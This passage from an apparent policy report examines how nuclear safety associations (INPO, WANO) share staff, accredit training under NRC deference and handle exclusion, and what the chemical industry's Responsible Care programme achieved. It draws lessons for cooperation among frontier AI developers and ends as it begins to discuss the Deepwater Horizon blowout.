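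Plants can also lend workers directly to one another. In 2015, members of the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of American nuclear utilities, lent skilled workers for a total of 4,382 days and charged $42 an hour on average. With ten-hour days, that comes to about $1.84 million. Utilities Service Alliance's *Personnel sharing has many benefits for USA/STARS members* (2019) counts the whole sum as a saving for the lenders. This is generous, because the payment only covers what the worker costs, so the lender comes out ahead only if the worker would otherwise have had little to do. The alliance says this was often the case.

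The benefit to the borrowing plant is easier to see, because loaned staff already know the industry's rules and can start work quickly. Plants estimated that each loaned worker replaced up to two contractors. The Cook plant in Michigan borrowed 15 people for a single refuelling shutdown, according to the Utilities Service Alliance.

### Why strong plants help weak ones

Expert help is easier to withhold from non-members than event reports are. Outsiders cannot copy a visit as they might a document, so very little leaks to them. Withholding a visit also frees the team to help a member, whereas withholding a report saves almost nothing.

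An operator outside WANO could still hire consultants or retired engineers, ask the company that built its reactor for help, or borrow workers through a group such as the Utilities Service Alliance. A large company can also move experts between its own plants. The owner of a single struggling plant would therefore miss assistance missions most, and other members have most reason to fear that plant's failure. WANO has gone some way towards ruling out the threat of withholding help. At a general meeting in Abu Dhabi, its members promised support to Zaporizhzhia and Kursk, two plants close to the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. They also committed to ensuring that no member plant becomes isolated from the help it needs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*.

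It may seem odd that strong plants willingly supply experts, since they need less help themselves and their best people are presumably the ones INPO and WANO most want to borrow. On Olson's argument, a shared fear of accidents isn't enough to explain it, because each company would prefer that another company sent its engineers.

The benefits to the lender help to solve this problem, since a company that sends nobody doesn't get them. Visitors learn from the plants they visit and from one another. 黃 recalled that the team members at Prairie Island swapped ideas about maintenance and management, and that all of them gained a good deal from the visit. Constellation gets a better-trained manager whether or not the plants the manager visits improve.

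Some companies also have a formal duty to lend staff. Taiwan Power's agreement with INPO required it to keep an engineer in Atlanta, and 黃 was the 23rd person to fill the post.

These incentives may not always be enough. WANO felt the need to start a recruitment drive among its members' personnel departments, and about 200 people from more than 30 countries attended the first event. Lending staff may also become harder. Place told Gallier that the industry expects to need many more workers as it extends the lives of old plants and builds new ones, so companies will have fewer people to spare.

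### What loans between AI developers would need

Suppose attackers break into one frontier AI developer's network, and another developer has a security engineer who has dealt with the same group. Lending that engineer for a few weeks could help the victim a great deal, but it would also put a competitor's employee inside the company when it could hardly hide its weaknesses.

Nuclear utilities can tolerate this partly because many of them do not compete with one another. While evaluating Duke Energy's Brunswick plant in North Carolina, 黃 collected information on its staffing at his head office's request. Taiwan Power does not sell electricity in North Carolina, so this probably did Duke no harm. An AI developer would worry much more about a visitor from a rival who reported back on how many people worked on each project.

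Confidential material can also become public by accident. The Taiwanese government publishes reports of official trips online, including 黃's, so anyone can read the 2013 team's notes on the weaknesses of another company's plant. The notes omit the plant's name but include its output and the date it began commercial operation.

INPO already faces a version of this problem with companies that design new reactors. Unlike most utilities, these companies compete on technology, and INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them so that they can talk. AI developers could go further by restricting loans to subjects such as security and incident response, and by keeping visitors away from training methods and unreleased models. But nuclear companies lend good people largely because of what those people learn, so the lender gains less as limits tighten on what a visitor may see and reuse.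 This matters most for a leading developer, which would probably lend more expertise than it borrowed.

The lender would also worry that its engineer might not come back. The borrower could promise not to hire the engineer, but such promises are risky under American antitrust law. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to approach one another's employees. A clause that covered only the people on loan, for a limited time, would be easier to defend as a necessary part of a genuine collaboration. But it would not stop the engineer from resigning and applying elsewhere, and in California, where several leading developers are based, most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor are void.

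The loans could also raise antitrust concerns, because they would give rivals a regular channel for sensitive information. INPO withholds data on power markets and individual employees from its members. As a similar precaution, staff visiting another AI developer would have to stay away from information about prices, salaries and release dates. The developers could also describe the scheme to the Justice Department beforehand and ask whether it would object, although a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits.

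Two leading developers have recently agreed to give outside evaluators access in a different way. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had agreed to admit assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors will also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

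These assessors examine the company and inform the public, whereas an INPO assistance team helps a plant, usually in confidence. None of the assessors works for a rival developer, which removes much of the worry about trade secrets and most of the need for limits on hiring. But it also means no developer is lending its expertise, so a company that needs someone who has run a frontier lab's security will not get that person this way.

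The arrangements do show that developers can let outsiders see their internal work despite the fear of leaks. But each company made its own agreements, which weakens the case that only an association can provide loaned staff. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may see how two competitors deal with the same safety problem. If the agreements allow METR to pass on general lessons, both developers could get some of the value of benchmarking without lending staff to a competitor or joining an association.

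## Training accreditation that the nuclear regulator accepts

INPO also offers its members a benefit that depends on the government. Federal rules require every American nuclear plant to train its staff systematically, and the NRC accepts accreditation through INPO's National Academy for Nuclear Training as a way of meeting them. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation. This arrangement is the clearest nuclear example of regulatory deference, in which a regulator accepts an industry body's checks in place of some of its own.

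The NRC's training rule, *§ 50.120 Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*, covers nine kinds of worker, including shift supervisors, chemistry technicians and maintenance staff. A separate rule covers the operators the NRC licenses to run the reactor. The training rule requires plants to use a "systems approach to training" but doesn't set a syllabus. The approach has five steps, in which the plant works out what a job requires, derives learning objectives from that, designs and gives the training, tests the trainees, and revises the course based on how they perform at work. For example, if technicians kept calibrating a pressure gauge wrongly, the plant would be expected to trace the mistake back to the course and revise it.

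### From a policy statement to a rule

In 1979, the Kemeny Commission recommended accredited training for operators. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984, according to the agency's history of the subject, *Training and Qualification*.

By then INPO had begun accrediting plants' training, and the industry did not want a rule. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, warned the NRC that one would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Other industry representatives argued that under a rule, utilities would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements instead of aiming higher. They asked for a non-binding policy statement instead. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, was unimpressed. In a dispute that year over how much experience each shift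 of operators should have, he wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

The industry mostly got its way in March 1985, when the NRC published a policy statement that endorsed INPO's programme and put off any new rule for two years, provided that utilities kept their promise to get their training accredited. INPO's president, Zack Pate, put pressure on the slower utilities by saying that INPO would publicly identify those that missed their deadlines and that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment". The NRC's staff observed the process for two years, audited accredited training at eight utilities, and were satisfied. The NRC kept the arrangement in a revised statement in 1988.

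Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued, and in April 1990 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that policy statements were not enough. Congress had told the NRC to establish requirements, and the court held that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal.

The NRC now had to write a rule, and it wrote one that fitted what INPO was already doing. The commissioners unanimously rejected their staff's first draft as too prescriptive and told them to make the rule cover the same jobs as the industry's programme. The final rule came out in April 1993. According to the notice sent for publication with *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), a plant can show that it complies by staying accredited and running the accredited programme effectively. A plant can also comply without accreditation. Almost all of the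 30 people and companies that commented on the draft were from the industry, and their comments led to one change in the rule's text, which gave a job category the name INPO used.

The lawsuit therefore changed the system's legal basis much more than its practice, but it meant that utilities could no longer drop the training if they lost interest. The NRC's analysis of the rule suggests they might have had reason to do so. It estimated that maintaining the programmes would cost the industry $73 million over the remaining lives of its reactors, and would save it only $31 million in accident damage to its own plants. The benefit to workers and the public from lower radiation exposure came to $313 million, or about $125 million if discounted at the same 10 per cent a year as the industry's costs. These figures depend on a guess, informed by expert ratings of plants, that better training would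 cut human error by 20 per cent. They also leave out what utilities gain from fewer shutdowns. But if they are roughly right, much of the value of good training goes to people who don't pay for it.

### What the NRC and INPO agreed

The NRC and INPO divide the work under a memorandum of agreement. They signed the current one in December 2022, and it was still in force for their public meeting in August 2026, according to NRC's *The annual meeting between the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO*. An earlier version, NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), describes accreditation as "a means but not a requirement" for satisfying the training rule. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require.

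Under the 2007 terms, the NRC nominates people from outside its staff to sit on the accrediting board with full voting rights. NRC staff may watch selected board meetings, but not the private deliberations. They also observe at least one accreditation visit a year, if the plant's owner agrees. When INPO finds a problem with a plant's training, the NRC lets INPO get it corrected unless the problem is significant for safety and the NRC has no other reasonable way to do its job.

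The NRC also agreed not to cite INPO's training documents as a way of satisfying its requirements, to avoid "codifying" them, or turning the industry's own standards into law. The industry had worried about codification since 1984, because a utility has less reason to support an ambitious standard if the government may later enforce it.

### How a plant gets accredited

A plant starts by evaluating its own training, with help from INPO's staff. A team from INPO and other utilities then visits to check the programmes and writes a report, and INPO follows up on the team's recommendations. INPO planned to switch in July 2023 from a single team visit to several site visits spread over the accreditation cycle, according to NRC (2023). INPO and the plant would still review whether the training was ready before it went to the board.

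The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit a training programme. Its 16 to 24 members are drawn from the nuclear industry, universities, industrial training outside the nuclear sector, and NRC nominees. Five of them sit on each case, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The panel can award or renew accreditation, defer a decision, put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Each plant's accreditation comes up for renewal every six years.

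Utilities cannot outvote the panel's outside majority to protect one of their own. INPO still manages the process and collects most of the evidence, so the panel's independence depends partly on how candidly INPO reports what it finds.

### What happens when a plant falls short

A plant on probation may still comply with the training rule, because the board judges training against what the industry calls a standard of excellence, which is higher than the legal minimum.

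The NRC does look into it, though. According to the NRC's history, its inspectors read INPO's report at the plant and discuss the problems with the plant's managers and NRC headquarters. If they find nothing significant for safety, the NRC may do nothing more. Otherwise it can re-examine the operators, inspect the training, or ask the owner to justify keeping the plant running. It normally waits until probation ends before inspecting, which gives the plant time to fix the problem.

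Withdrawal of accreditation is more serious. The plant has to report the circumstances to the NRC, which inspects immediately if the cause was a breakdown in the training process or a significant safety issue. The agency can follow up with legal orders if necessary, according to its 2026 national report. But a plant that still complies with the rule may face no further action.

### What the recognition is worth

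A plant without accreditation would still have to train the same workers using the same five steps, so the cost of training doesn't count towards the value of accreditation. The NRC estimated in 1993 that the industry had spent about $63 million (in 1983 dollars) building these training programmes, and that maintaining them would cost $8.3 million a year (in 1990 dollars), or about $68,000 a year for each of the 122 reactors then running or under construction.

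The NRC would no longer take the plant's training largely on trust, so the plant would have to show the NRC directly that its programmes met the rule. Under the draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* that the NRC issued in July 2026, reviewers check how the plant chose which tasks to teach, how it wrote its objectives and exams, whether its instructors know their subject and whether it uses the results to improve the courses. They also observe training and interview staff. Unless the NRC approved the plant's operator training, each application for an operator's licence would also need details of the applicant's training and experience.

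This would be a nuisance, but probably not very expensive. In 1993 the NRC estimated that it spent about $150,000 a year inspecting and auditing training across the whole industry, or roughly $1,200 per reactor. If an unaccredited reactor needed 100 times as much attention and its owner paid for all of it, the bill would be about $120,000 a year, or around $300,000 in today's money. INPO's budget works out at more than $1 million a year for each American reactor. On these assumptions, avoiding NRC inspections would save an owner far less than membership costs.

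The calculation leaves out plant staff's time and, more importantly, the risk of a dispute over training. A reactor cannot run without licensed operators, so if a dispute delayed their licences and kept the reactor shut for even a few days, the lost revenue could easily exceed several years of inspection costs. An owner might well pay a good deal to avoid that risk, but it is hard to say how much because nobody has tried operating without accreditation. All operating plants had accredited training in 2023, according to the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023).

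Accreditation is also an odd incentive because it is harder to get than the regulatory approval it replaces. Gregg Ludlam, who managed nuclear training at the utility Entergy, said in Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs' Accreditation* that accreditation standards exceed federal requirements. An owner who only wanted to satisfy the law could choose the NRC's lower standard and accept more inspections. The regulator's deference can hold an association together, in nuclear power or among AI developers, only if the regulator's own route is considerably slower, costlier or less predictable than the association's.

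The industry's largest benefit from the regulator's deference was arguably the rule itself, which leaves each plant free to design its own courses. But every plant gets that benefit, accredited or not, so a plant would not lose it by being excluded from the association.

INPO can withdraw accreditation fairly safely, unlike incident reports and assistance missions. A plant that stops receiving warnings about faulty valves becomes more dangerous to everyone, whereas one that loses accreditation gets more attention from the NRC, which should make it safer if anything. But NRC oversight also makes losing accreditation a weaker penalty, because the plant still has a lawful way to keep running.

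### Whether a non-member could get it

The training rule does not mention INPO or require plants to belong to it. It is less clear whether INPO would accredit a non-member's training. The 2007 agreement describes self-evaluations by "member utilities" but does not address non-members, and the question has not arisen for operating plants because all their owners are members.

This situation may soon arise for companies developing new reactors, some of which have little contact with INPO. Place said that INPO was working with them to adapt accreditation to their needs. No accreditation programme for advanced reactors existed when the NRC wrote its 2026 draft guidance, and the NRC would have to approve one before relying on it. Until then, these companies will have to submit their training directly to the NRC, whether or not they join INPO. The newer licensing route, Part 53, wouldn't change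 this because it has a similar training requirement, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

### The case against deference, and the reply

Critics have long objected that the arrangement hides failures from the public. In April 1990 Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' group concerned about a New York reactor, complained to Senator Alfonse D'Amato that INPO was operating "in lieu of the NRC" but in secret. In its letter, which D'Amato (1990) forwarded to the NRC, the group cited leaked INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and said they described many problems that the NRC's licensing process had never documented. The group also quoted a memorandum in which INPO defended secrecy by arguing that publicity might push the NRC to act on INPO's findings.

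The letter was about INPO's plant evaluations, but the objection also applies to accreditation. When a board puts a plant on probation, the NRC's public inspection report notes that inspectors reviewed INPO's report and discusses any significant safety issues. According to the NRC's history, the inspection report leaves out the programme's accreditation status. People living near the plant may therefore never learn that its training fell short of the industry's own standard.

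The NRC could see INPO's findings, contrary to what the group suggested. The agreement in force at the time, enclosed with the letter, said INPO expected its members to let the NRC read evaluation reports. NRC managers could also read them in Atlanta. But if officials read a report without keeping a copy, the public has no copy to request.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, used the Freedom of Information Act to request INPO reports that the NRC had on file. In 1992 the full appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public. The court also held that the act does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. The case was not about accreditation, but the same reasoning would probably protect accreditation reports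 that INPO hands over voluntarily.

Deference may also weaken the regulator, because an agency that rarely examines training in depth could lose the ability to judge it and would then have little choice but to accept the industry's verdict. There are some signs of this. In the early 1990s the NRC decided to inspect training only when it had a specific reason to. Under the 1988 agreement, it expected to observe about 20 per cent of INPO's accreditation visits, but in 2022 it observed only one. INPO had another 19 visits scheduled for 2023, so if 2022 was similar, the NRC probably observed closer to 5 per cent that year.

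However, the NRC watches other parts of the process closely and has kept its powers. Its staff attended 19 of the 20 board meetings in the year to May 2023. It reviews or writes operators' licensing exams, administers all the operating tests and decides who gets a licence. Each year it also carries out more than 500 inspections of how plants keep licensed operators' skills up to date.

The results look good so far. From 2018 to 2022, the NRC attributed 35 of its 1,912 inspection findings, or just under 2 per cent, to weak training, and it rated all 35 as being of very low safety significance. These figures are better evidence about operators, whom the NRC tests itself, than about maintenance staff and technicians, whose training it seldom inspects without a reason. An inspector who finds a badly repaired pump, for example, may blame the procedure or the supervisor without looking at the training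 course.

The NRC could answer part of the criticism by publishing which programmes are on probation, without seeing or publishing any more of INPO's reports. INPO usually defends secrecy by arguing that people speak more openly in private. That is a good reason to keep interviews and detailed findings confidential, but a weaker reason to conceal that a programme is on probation. Publishing this might make boards more reluctant to impose probation, which would be a real drawback. But INPO was willing to name the laggards in the 1980s, when it needed to persuade the NRC that the industry could police its own training.

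## Who is admitted and whether anyone is shut out

A plant that loses its training accreditation can still belong to INPO. A harsher penalty would be to shut its owner out of the association, which would cut off all the reports, visits and comparisons. There is no documented case of INPO or WANO doing this to any operator, even Russia's operator after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### What the rules allow

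In its chapter of the NRC's 2026 national report, INPO outlines a board-approved policy for dealing with difficult members. The policy applies when a member does not respond to INPO, cannot or will not fix a significant safety problem, keeps performing poorly, or has its training accreditation put on probation or withdrawn. INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the member's chief executive and, if necessary, with its board of directors. If the member still does not respond, INPO may suspend its membership.

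INPO has used the milder steps. In some cases the chief executives dealt with the problem between themselves. In others INPO went to the utility's board, or the utility appeared before INPO's own board. But INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) said that suspension "has never been needed". There has presumably been no suspension since then, because INPO's website still describes the membership of every licensed American operator as continuous.

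INPO expected suspension to significantly affect a utility's ability to keep operating, partly because the utility would find it harder to get insurance. NRC rules require reactor owners to have insurance or equivalent protection against damage at their own sites, so this is a serious threat. An owner could probably run a reactor for some time without other companies' event reports, but it could not easily go without insurance. Much of the force of suspension would therefore come from insurers rather than from the loss of any club good INPO produces.

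A threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Some utilities may have given way because they knew that suspension was the next step, and others because they disliked explaining themselves to a board full of other chief executives. Nobody outside INPO can tell which mattered more, because INPO does not publish the cases.

Short of suspension, INPO moves a poorly performing plant into one of the categories that get more attention, the highest of which is special focus. The plant's managers may not welcome this, but the plant gets more of INPO's expertise than a good performer does.

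WANO's rules for suspending or expelling a member are harder to establish, because no public document appears to set them out. Its behaviour since 2022 is the best available evidence of how it would handle such a case.

### Ukraine's operator and Rosatom

WANO assigns members to regional centres, mostly by geography. Energoatom, the state company that operates Ukraine's nuclear power plants, had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989 but had begun to move away before the war. Under an agreement reported in World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*, the Paris centre was to handle all its peer reviews from 2022.

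Russian forces seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, and the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant by 4 March. Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, then addressed the leaders of WANO's Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo centres. According to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia's nuclear terrorism*, he made four proposals:

- Energoatom should work with WANO through the Paris or Atlanta centre.
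- WANO should create a new centre for operators of VVERs, the Soviet-designed water-cooled reactors that both Ukraine and Russia run, and consider closing the Moscow centre.
- WANO should consider urgent missions to Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia without involving the Moscow centre.
- The industry should ask the United Nations, NATO and governments for a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and for a ban on Russian military operations within 30 kilometres of nuclear sites.

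None of the four was a request to expel Rosatom, the Russian state corporation whose subsidiary Rosenergoatom runs Russia's nuclear plants. Ukraine has pressed for Russia's isolation mainly elsewhere. Kotin raised the question of sanctions on Rosatom at an industry exhibition in Paris, according to Energoatom's *ZNPP occupation for over 20 months is a gross violation* (2023). In January 2026 Ukraine's energy minister called for Russia's suspension from the IAEA's governing board, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine calls for Russia's removal from IAEA governing board* (2026).

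WANO quickly agreed to change Energoatom's own affiliation, and on 31 March 2022 its board moved the company and all 15 of its reactors to the Paris centre, according to *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The Chornobyl plant, which has a separate membership, followed in July. In Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant's managers said that the occupation had made it impossible to stay with the Moscow centre, and that the centre's failure to condemn Russia's actions was the deciding reason for leaving. They stressed that the plant would remain in WANO. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier that several utilities had switched from Moscow to Paris because of the war, but did not name them.

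There is no public sign that WANO considered expelling Rosatom. In October 2022 its board resolved to preserve the association's unity and to keep any member's plant from becoming isolated from the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. At its Abu Dhabi meeting two years later, WANO promised support for Zaporizhzhia and Kursk, both under Russian control. A representative of Zaporizhzhia's operator spoke to TASS, Russia's state news agency, in Abu Dhabi after the meeting, which suggests that the Russian side had sent delegates.

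Other nuclear bodies did suspend Russian members. The EUR Association, through which European utilities try to influence the design of new plants, suspended Rosenergoatom until further notice. The Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia effective May 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*.

These suspensions were easier to justify on safety grounds. Denying a Russian operator a say in what European utilities want from future designs does not make its reactors more dangerous. Politics probably mattered too. The EUR Association said it was acting in line with authorities and regulators, and governments run the Nuclear Energy Agency. WANO also includes operators from countries such as China that did not join the Western sanctions, so an attempt to expel Rosatom might have split the organization.

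### What expulsion would have cost the other members

Rosenergoatom runs more than 30 of the roughly 460 reactors in WANO. If WANO expelled it, every other member would lose access to Rosenergoatom's event reports. For an American utility, these would be a small share of the reports available. They would matter more to Energoatom, because 13 of its 15 reactors are VVER-1000s, a type that Russia also runs, and Lester and McCabe's work on American and French reactors suggests that operators probably learn most from plants like their own. So although Energoatom had the strongest reason to want Rosatom out of WANO, it also had an unusual amount to lose, at least if the Russian reports were still candid. That is hard to know because WANO keeps them confidential.

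The threat of expulsion is most credible against the smallest members, because the others lose least by carrying it out. If each of 460 reactors produced one useful report a year, an expelled owner of a single reactor would lose access to 459 reports a year, while each other member would lose one. An expelled owner of 35 reactors would lose 425, but each other member would lose 35.

An association of frontier AI developers would have far fewer members than WANO. If it had five members that contributed equally and it expelled one, each of the remaining four would lose a quarter of the reports it received from others.

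Expulsion would also leave the Russian plants less closely watched. Their national regulator would still inspect them, but WANO would no longer send teams or check their figures every quarter. WANO most wants its people at a plant when the situation there is worrying, and expulsion would keep them away. By October 2022, for example, shelling had damaged the Zaporizhzhia plant and it had lost its connections to outside power. Engkvist told World Nuclear News that WANO would normally have arranged a peer review immediately, but could not do so until its staff would be safe.

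WANO's promise never to isolate a member's plant also prevents it from credibly threatening to do so, even if the member takes part in the military occupation of someone else's plant, as Kotin accused Rosatom of doing. The Ukrainian operators partly got around this by changing centres, which let them show their disapproval and stop dealing with Moscow while keeping their own access to WANO. The Moscow centre lost several members as a result, but no reactor lost its ties to the industry.

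### Newcomers who must be persuaded

With new reactor companies, the associations have the opposite problem. INPO and WANO want them to join, and many are in no hurry.

In April 2026, Camacho asked the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors about their plans. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's supplier programme, which is a looser connection than full membership. Oklo hoped to join that programme within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but would not commit to it. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

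Aalo's reason was that it first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. That is sensible from the company's point of view, because it can't tell how much INPO's checks would add until it knows what the law will require. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the gains in reliability that INPO's members have, and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

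INPO's main argument to newcomers is that the whole industry shares a reputation. That explains why existing utilities want newcomers to join, but a newcomer can benefit from the other companies' caution without paying for INPO.

WANO puts more emphasis on what newcomers would get. In November 2023 its chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, urged companies building small modular reactors to join years before start-up so that they could use its help for new units. WANO has created a membership category for companies that are still choosing, licensing or building a plant. World Nuclear News reports that WANO intends them to become full voting members when they pour the first concrete for the part of the plant that houses the reactor. A company can therefore draw on the association's expertise before it has any operating experience to contribute, but existing members also gain if a first-time operator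 makes fewer mistakes.

INPO accepted TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates helped to found, as a full member in July 2026. According to TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026), it is the first advanced reactor company to become an operating member. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and expects to complete it in 2030. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028.

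The NRC had issued the construction permit in March 2026 and building began in April, so TerraPower did not need to be a member to start work. Its chief executive spoke of the company's commitment to safety and reliability and mentioned no particular benefit. But TerraPower has practical reasons to join. It will need trained operators before it can run the reactor, and its insurers are likely to take INPO's standards into account. Trouble at the first plant could also put at risk its agreement with Meta for up to eight more by 2035.

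### Agreements to protect designs

A company interested in INPO may still worry about telling it too much, because INPO also works with its rivals. By April 2026 INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven companies outside its supplier programme and was in early talks with another five. The programme included 11 reactor vendors.

Members already have to keep INPO's reports confidential. Under these agreements, INPO in turn promises to protect the information of a company that has not joined. It must make this promise before it can discuss what help the company might need.

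The terms are not public, but under any such agreement, the more of a company's information INPO has to keep confidential, the less it can tell other members about problems with the design. INPO could probably still describe a fault in an ordinary pump in a general report, but it might be unable to describe a fault in a novel fuel usefully without revealing how the fuel works. Place told Gallier that INPO was aiming for "the right level of sharing", and he wanted developers to share experience from construction as well as operation. Without that sharing, newcomers could learn much more from the old plants than the old plants, or other newcomers, learn from them.

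### Which kind of loss gives firms a reason to cooperate

Expulsion would take benefits away from a company that already relies on them, so it ought to be the most painful kind of exclusion. The nuclear record doesn't show that it works as an incentive, because nobody has used it. At INPO it is at most a last resort backed by insurers, and at WANO it hardly seems to be an option.

An association could instead keep a company as a member but reduce its services. Apart from accreditation, INPO and WANO tend to do the opposite and send more help to members that perform badly. The export controls that limit what INPO shares with WANO are a legal restriction, not a punishment.

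Only companies that have never joined go without full membership, and they do so largely by choice. Membership seems to matter more to a company as it gets closer to running a plant. A company with only a design on paper has no operators to train and no reactor to compare with others, so the dues and scrutiny may well outweigh the benefits. Once it is preparing to load fuel, INPO's training, insurers' expectations and WANO's visits matter much more.

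The prospect of those benefits is the incentive that most plausibly works in the nuclear record, though it is more an offer than a threat. TerraPower is weak evidence for it, because the company was already in INPO's supplier programme and has far more at stake in its first plant than a start-up testing a very small reactor. The companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme will be a better test as they approach commercial operation, since several have so far seen little reason to join.

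## Chemical and offshore oil associations that offered reputation and shared equipment

The chemical and offshore oil industries also set up safety bodies after disasters, but unlike in American nuclear power, some companies did not join. In the chemical industry, this has let researchers compare members with non-members. The chemical industry's programme mainly improved its members' reputations, while one of the offshore bodies gives its members a share in equipment for stopping undersea oil leaks.

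### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls showed that few people distinguished one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

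The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to follow certain practices but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing cuts in waste but didn't say how large. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

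Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but by the time King and Lenox studied it, it had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They used the reports of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given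 size and type would normally emit in a given year, and compared that with what it did emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

After putting these figures on a common scale, they looked at how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

In one analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. In another, which in effect compared each company with itself, the difference was no longer significant. However, the second analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect a difference. Members may have improved more slowly, but there is no sign that the programme made them improve faster.

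The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led campaigners and customers to put more pressure on non-members.

### Why a good name can attract the wrong members

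A company with frequent leaks has the most to gain from a respected label. If it is sued, for example, it can cite the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The firms keenest to join are therefore the ones the association least wants, a problem economists call adverse selection. The label may also relieve members of outside pressure to improve, and a member whose plants nobody inspects can make less effort to prevent leaks, a problem known as moral hazard.

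Responsible Care's scrutiny placed very little burden on its members (S in the condition for staying in an association). This made it easy for companies to stay in, but also made the label a poor guide to how they behaved.

The data partly fit this account. Members polluted more than similar companies, but this is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems, because most of the 1990 members already belonged to the trade association when it added Responsible Care to their obligations, and they may have joined for its lobbying. Companies that joined after 1990 are better evidence, and they also polluted more than comparable non-members, though by a smaller margin. Members were also larger and better known on average, so some probably joined to protect a valuable name.

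A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, a method that tries to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics of the companies that choose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

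By then the programme was changing. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported Lenox's findings in 2002, and an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

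It is doubtful whether certification has done that, at least for pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect. An earlier version (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported that members' plants had higher emissions throughout and that certification did not make those emissions fall faster.

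This fits poorly with the theory of clubs, because Potoski and Prakash recommend outside audits as one remedy. One possible explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one without emitting much less. Certification may also have improved things that these studies did not measure, such as worker safety.

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted

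On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, releasing an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP took 87 days to stop the leak.

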